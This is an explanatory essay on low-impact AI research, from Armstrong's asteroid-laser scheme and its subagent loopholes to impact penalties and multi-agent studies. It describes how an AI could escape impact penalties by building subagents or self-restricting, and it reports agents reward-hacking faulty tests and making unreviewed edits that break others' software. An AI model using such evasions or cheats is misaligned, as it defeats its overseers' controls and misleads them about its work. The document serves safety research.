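Armstrong combined these pieces in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, posted in July 2015. Alice now writes the motivation of a robot that will move around, see things and then aim the laser, instead of sending a coordinate. Alice's own goals are unchanged, but it must write the robot's utility using only natural concepts. The evidence in the formula comes from an imaginary random sample of space at the moment both AIs start, which Alice can't influence. If the formula used real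 evidence, a powerful AI could make "bleen" natural by smashing clocks and putting bleen detectors everywhere.

To deal with concepts that are close copies of Y, Armstrong added a limit on how far their probabilities may swing. For every combination of values a that the concepts can take,

1/100 ≤ P(Z = a | Y) / P(Z = a | ¬Y) ≤ 100

A second robot is nearly certain to be there if Bob is on and extremely unlikely if Bob is off. The statement "There is a second robot" therefore breaks the limit, so the robot's goals can't refer to it. The asteroid stays within the limit because Armstrong assumes that a well-aimed laser reduces the odds that the asteroid hits only by a factor of about ten. So the robot should keep aiming and stay harmless when it meets the second robot.

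The limit is loose, however, because the signal that is right 99% of the time has a ratio of 99 and barely passes. To exclude it, the design would have to rely on a further rule that bans any concept that can be split into natural parts that swing more.

One commenter doubted that the robot would aim at all. Aiming is harmless only if Bob is off, and the robot's goals can't include that assumption. The robot has to allow for the other robot being on, in which case aiming has a large effect. Armstrong agreed that the two goals conflict when Bob is on, but said the construction was an attempt to extend both anyway. It can succeed only if the robot's definition of low impact allows a tenfold change in the odds of an asteroid strike.

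Another commenter found a way around the rules with a sub-subagent. The robot's goal could be to create another agent whose source code is a fixed text, S. Whether the robot has done this doesn't depend on Bob, so the concept looks natural, but S could be a program that does something drastic only if Bob is on. Armstrong replied that the concept can be split. If S starts a nuclear war only when Bob is on, then in worlds where Bob is on, but not in the others, a war is evidence that the robot created S. The commenter answered that the same argument rules out the task itself, since the destruction of the asteroid is evidence of a correct coordinate only if Bob is on. During this exchange Armstrong wrote that the objection "might be the fatal flaw".

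He then suggested that the robot could use "the asteroid hits the Earth" as a concept instead of "the laser hits the asteroid", because the probability of the first changes by only a factor of ten. But he conceded that this work only limited how much more likely a large event could become, and that a hundredfold increase was not safe for something like nuclear war. If a war had a 0.5% chance with Bob off, the limit would allow a 50% chance with Bob on.

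Armstrong's revised limit was 2, which would allow only 1%. The change in the asteroid's chance of hitting is now too large for that limit, so he made an exception by having the designers compare only worlds in which someone announces, a week later, that the asteroid missed. This is the "probability pump" again, and it might work here if the asteroid has a fair chance of missing without the laser. But a limit of 2 would still let an AI double the chance of a nuclear war, which is hardly a low impact.

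Armstrong expected two kinds of failure to be harmless. If Alice can't write a low-impact robot with the permitted concepts, it does nothing. If it evades the attempt to increase its impact, it remains a low-impact AI that achieves little. The dangerous failure is that the rules against splitting concepts don't work. Nothing then extends the robot's good behaviour to worlds with Bob on, and what it does there is undefined. Armstrong noted that nothing would be pushing it towards harm, but thought it could still be dangerous. Overall, he wrote, "I'm not sure the idea is sound, at least not yet."

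Armstrong and Levinstein are no more confident. They admit there are "no easy ways" to tell natural concepts from ones that look artificial, such as "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on". They describe the research as ongoing.

### Concept extrapolation

In 2020 Armstrong described a more general form of the problem, "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind an AI's goals break down as its model of the world changes. "Concept extrapolation" means extending those concepts sensibly to the new model. Grue is part of the difficulty here too, because a reward for counting red cubes fits the training data just as well if it leaves out one particular red cube that the AI will meet only later. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded the company Aligned AI, argue that measures of impact work in typical situations but break down in unusual ones,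 so solving concept extrapolation would make low-impact AI possible.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP interview, Armstrong placed concept extrapolation at "the very center" of AI alignment, but knew of no theory showing that it must work or must fail. One lesson from the early experiments resembles his account of grue. If every training image shows the same digit twice, one above the other, an AI could divide the images into top and bottom or into hundreds of smaller pieces. The useful division depends on which pieces no longer vary together in the new images.

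*Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, applies the idea to AIs that tamper with the signal measuring their success, as Alice might do with the telescope. *CoinRun* (2023) uses a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to collect the coin. After training, the coin is placed elsewhere. An agent using the team's algorithm, ACE, solved this test, a result the paper calls "a good start".

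*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest results. ACE trains several classifiers on the same labelled data, then pushes them to disagree confidently about new, unlabelled examples. It does this only for the examples where they already disagree most, so that they learn "naturally" different concepts without disagreeing "artificially" about everything else. One test used photographs of birds in which the kind of bird usually matched the background, with labels only for the birds. The best version of ACE identified the birds 92.8% of the time and the backgrounds 90.7%, compared with 84.7% and 63.1% for ordinary training. ACE also came close to the best specialized method on one of two tests of detecting tampered measurements.

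Daniels and colleagues report two main limitations of ACE. It needs a good estimate of how often the concepts disagree in the new data, and its classifiers may disagree about irrelevant features.

For Alice, the competing concepts would be "harmless" and "harmless if Bob is off". ACE would need examples of worlds with Bob on where the two concepts differ, and a person to choose the right concept. In those worlds the designers could also check the robot's behaviour directly, which the original scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. ACE also assumes that human concepts have natural boundaries in the data, whereas the 2015 formula was meant to define what makes a concept natural.

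EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* lists ACE among the methods that the company has turned into patents and products. The 2025 paper seems to be the latest full account of the research. Its experiments use image and text classifiers, and none involves a low-impact AI or a subagent.

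## Later views: limiting one AI's impact and the combined impact of many

Most later researchers tried to get useful work from a single low-impact AI instead of splitting a task between AIs. They tried either telling the AI which effects it may have or improving the penalty on its impact.

### Effects that follow from success

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Low impact* for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. It describes an AI that completes one bounded task, such as painting every car pink or curing cancer, with as few side effects as it can. Yudkowsky hoped that "few side effects" would have a simple core that an AI could learn, unlike "no bad effects".

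Completing a task also has side effects. If an AI cures cancer, patients notice, hospitals lose income and the population grows. An AI that counted all of this as impact might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but an AI told to paint cars might use nanomachines that go on copying themselves, and the exemption would cover that too. If the designers exempt only the good consequences, they have to define "good", which the low-impact approach was meant to avoid.

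Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could aim for the consequences that most ways of doing its task would have, a test that doesn't mention values. For example, most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice, and very few fill the world with nanomachines. The test fails for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant, because people want it to prevent a radiation leak even if most ways of shutting the plant down cause one. The fallback is to ask people, either by having the designers approve the few further effects they expect or by having the AI list its plan's largest effects for the operators to check.

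An AI that helped to prevent a later catastrophe could change the whole future. Yudkowsky did not want the penalty to include this intended effect, or to push the AI towards a plan that was less likely to work. For the asteroid, the designers would have to approve "the Earth survives" as an effect. But everything that anyone does afterwards follows from the Earth surviving, so it is hard to say which effects the exemption would not cover. Alice and Bob need no exemption, because neither counts the worlds in which the laser hits.

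### Measuring what an agent can do

Coarse graining measures changes in the world, while the two best-known later penalties measure changes in what the AI can do. *Low impact agency* gives the formulas for both penalties.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind developed relative reachability, which penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. Suppose the AI needs N steps to get from state s to state y. The reachability of y is then γ^N, where γ is a number slightly below 1. It equals 1 if the AI is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With b as the baseline state and |S| as the number of possible states, the penalty is

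d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

where the sum runs over every state y. Suppose half of all states contain an unbroken vase, and the AI could reach each of them with a value of 0.9. Breaking the vase costs 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Moving the vase costs almost nothing, because the AI can put it back.

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, also penalises gains. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which need not be things anyone wants. Q_i(s, a) is how well the AI could do at goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

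Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|

If the AI could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals, and seizing a data centre would raise the scores to 15, 14 and 10, the penalty would be 9/30, or 0.3. Relative reachability would give no penalty for the same gain in power.

This formula uses a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the AI finishes a piece of work, it becomes part of the starting point, so the AI has no reason to undo it. The weakness of this baseline is that doing nothing can be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is on a bend and will crash unless it steers.

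The two penalties treat stopping an asteroid differently. If every state has the same weight, relative reachability penalizes the AI for all the ruined worlds it can no longer reach and gives it no credit for the intact ones. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the AI little if there is time to spare, because an AI that could still fire the laser a minute later hardly changes its abilities by firing now. At the last possible moment, however, doing nothing would leave the AI almost powerless, so saving the Earth counts as a huge gain in power and is heavily penalized. The small penalties are also a weakness, because the AI can destroy things with little penalty if they make no difference to its auxiliary goals.

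### Escaping the penalty through a subagent

Armstrong found in 2015 that Alice could build a robot that was harmless only while Bob was off. In 2020, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* made a related argument against the newer penalties.

Armstrong's example is a grid with a blue button and a red button. The agent earns a reward when any robot steps on the blue one. The penalty depends on how easily the agent could get a robot onto the red one. The agent can assemble and program a second robot from parts that lie next to it.

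With the stepwise baseline, the agent avoids the penalty entirely. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever earns the most reward. While the agent works, its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its ability stays the same and it incurs no penalty. After switching the robot on, the agent does nothing forever. Its action then matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero no matter what the robot does.

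A baseline in which the agent never acts is stricter. The agent starts eight squares from the red button and is penalized if it comes any closer. The short corridor to the blue button passes near the red one, so the agent has to take the longer route. The robot can take the short corridor, because the penalty measures only the agent's own ability. This works only if the agent gives up control of the robot. If the robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could get the red button pressed at once, and the penalty would rise. The robot also can't step on the red button itself, since the agent could then collect that reward just by waiting. Using the robot therefore weakens a rule against being *able* to press the button into a rule against pressing it.

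In Armstrong's most extreme version, the agent sits in a box inside a powerful subagent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. An agent can also restrict its own future actions instead of using a subagent. For instance, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass the red button without gaining the ability to press it.

Relative reachability works better with the stricter baseline, because it penalises lost abilities. An agent that gives its only legs to the robot and loses control of it would be penalised for its own immobility. But *Low impact agency* points out that a very powerful agent could do drastic things and still keep most states reachable. Coarse graining avoids the loophole if its baseline is a world where the AI was never turned on, because it counts a change whichever machine causes it. Alice's robot avoids that penalty for a different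 reason: Alice ignores every world where Bob is on.

### Doubts about the whole approach

A reader of Armstrong's post concluded that no short formula would be robust in a complicated world, and that a good measure would have to include facts about the environment, such as who is responsible for whom. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments.

Other sceptics doubted that even a good measure would help much. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but warned that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. Habryka had talked to several researchers who agreed, and to others who were excited about the work. Turner then wrote down the best reasons for pessimism. One was that a penalty protects people only while everyone uses it, so the first developer to set it too low or remove it could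 cause a catastrophe.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people lost control of it, without any single dramatic act. People would want AI to help them through such a period, and it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for that AI. Christiano thought the idea made most sense if people could already build an AI that would transform the world, had agreed not to, and were afraid of doing so by accident.

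*Low impact agency* offers a partial reply. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change, so an AI might learn impact more easily than values. Mistakes on the side of caution are also less serious, so the designers could count an act as high-impact if any one person thinks it is. This is a good reason to think that researchers can find a usable measure, but it doesn't address Christiano's doubt about what to use it for. The asteroid is an unusually favourable case because it is a single emergency with a clear solution.

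### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions don't mention.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adapt attainable utility preservation to control an agent while it works. The main model gives each possible action a score, U. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score each action and a cautious default action. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between their scores for the action and for the default. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, then updates the weight:

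new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the action did, α is the rate of harm the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after harm above α and less cautious after a harmless step.

They tested this on text-based adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for different kinds of wrongdoing. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

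| Setting | Ethical violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations without clearly reducing reward. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already counted the violations in every option to choose the one with the fewest as the default. In a second test, on software repairs, the overseers kept the amount of deliberate sabotage by a stronger model close to the chosen targets, but the system also completed fewer repairs.

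The method comes with a proof that the average harm over T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. The game runs used λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and T = 100. If λ̄ were 1, the second term would be 0.11, so a target of 5% would guarantee only 16%. The results were much better than that, and the guarantee tightens over longer runs.

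Overman and Bayati's method improves on lowering Armstrong's μ by hand, but it learns from harm that has already happened. They say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and even one AI takeover would be a catastrophe. They also assume that the default action is harmless, which is false when an asteroid is approaching. Unlike Armstrong's penalty, theirs does not measure change in general, because the overseers look for particular wrongs such as dishonesty and unfairness.

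### Small impacts that add up

Armstrong and Levinstein admit that, under their approach, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that nobody wants, even though each one's impact is small. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, but call this "a patch" rather than a general solution.

The patch works for one version of the problem, which Armstrong was the first to notice and *Low impact* describes. Two AIs have the same task, and each will take over if the other does nothing. Suppose the task has an impact of 0.5 and the backup is 99% reliable. The task will almost certainly get done without either AI, so each puts its own impact at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The patch makes each AI indifferent to worlds where the other is on, so it counts only worlds without a backup and puts its impact at the full 0.5.

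Indifference doesn't prevent harm that AIs cause together by accident. Suppose 200 AIs each run a factory that releases one unit of waste into the same river, and the fish die if the river contains more than 100 units. An AI that acts as if the others were off predicts one unit of waste and no dead fish. Dropping the indifference doesn't help, because the AI then predicts that the other 199 units will kill the fish anyway. The designers could start all 200 AIs with one signal and compare the river with all of them on to the river with all of them off. That would reveal the harm, but no AI could reduce it much by stopping alone. The designers would also have to decide how much of the penalty each AI should bear.

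Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, limit the combined side effects of robots that are harmless alone, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor only when several of them carry large shelves through it. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty for all the plans and assigns larger shares of it to robots that could have done more to reduce it. The robots then plan again, still putting their tasks first. In a test with two real robots, this method reduced the rate of side effects from 40.3% to 10.3%, while a method that treated the other robot as part of the surroundings raised it to 46.8%.

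This is the opposite of indifference, and it would defeat the asteroid scheme. If Alice and Bob shared a penalty for their joint impact, both would see that two correct coordinates change the Earth's future, and both might refuse to answer. The scheme works because each AI ignores their joint effects. For the same reason, it offers no protection against accidental joint harm. Designers who wanted the laser to hit but the fish to live would have to specify which joint effects they wanted. The monitor in the robot study also needs a definition of side effects, either given in advance or learned from people.

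### Evidence from groups of agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how language-model agents affect one another, and both show how far a group's behavior can differ from what its members would do alone. Neither study tested Armstrong's scheme, since the agents had no general impact penalty and were not indifferent to one another.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files, and a reviewer handled requests to change anyone else's. After two practice tasks the reviewer became unavailable. Nobody told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it, but in 58.8% of runs an agent changed one of its own files as an unreviewed favour to the other. Some tasks were set up so that the obvious change would break an absent team's software. On those tasks, 43.7% of favours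 did such damage, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate varied widely by model, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was below 2%.

They then compared ways to reduce the damage, using one model, GPT-6-Luna, and only tasks with traps. One was a penalty for harmful favours. Two others told the agents about the damage afterwards. One of these listed all recently edited files, and the other identified the exact change responsible. The last column is the product of the other two.

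| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| Exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favour. Naming the exact cause worked almost as well and left the agents more willing to help. In a separate test, telling the agents to edit only what their own tasks required stopped the harmful favours altogether, but it also stopped the safe favours that the other agent needed to finish its work. This instruction was the closest the study came to making the agents ignore each other.

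Cheating can spread among AI agents even when they do each other no favours. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that only a forbidden cheat could pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

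Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem in the same networks, nobody cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used the same kind of faulty test, so the rates may be very different for other work.

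Indifference might not prevent this kind of spread. Vaid suggests that other agents take an accepted cheat as permission and learn from it a method that works. An agent that acts as if it had no teammates could still copy the method from a file. The sealed version of the asteroid scheme would prevent this copying, because Alice and Bob never see each other's output, but agents that build on one another's work can't be kept apart this way.
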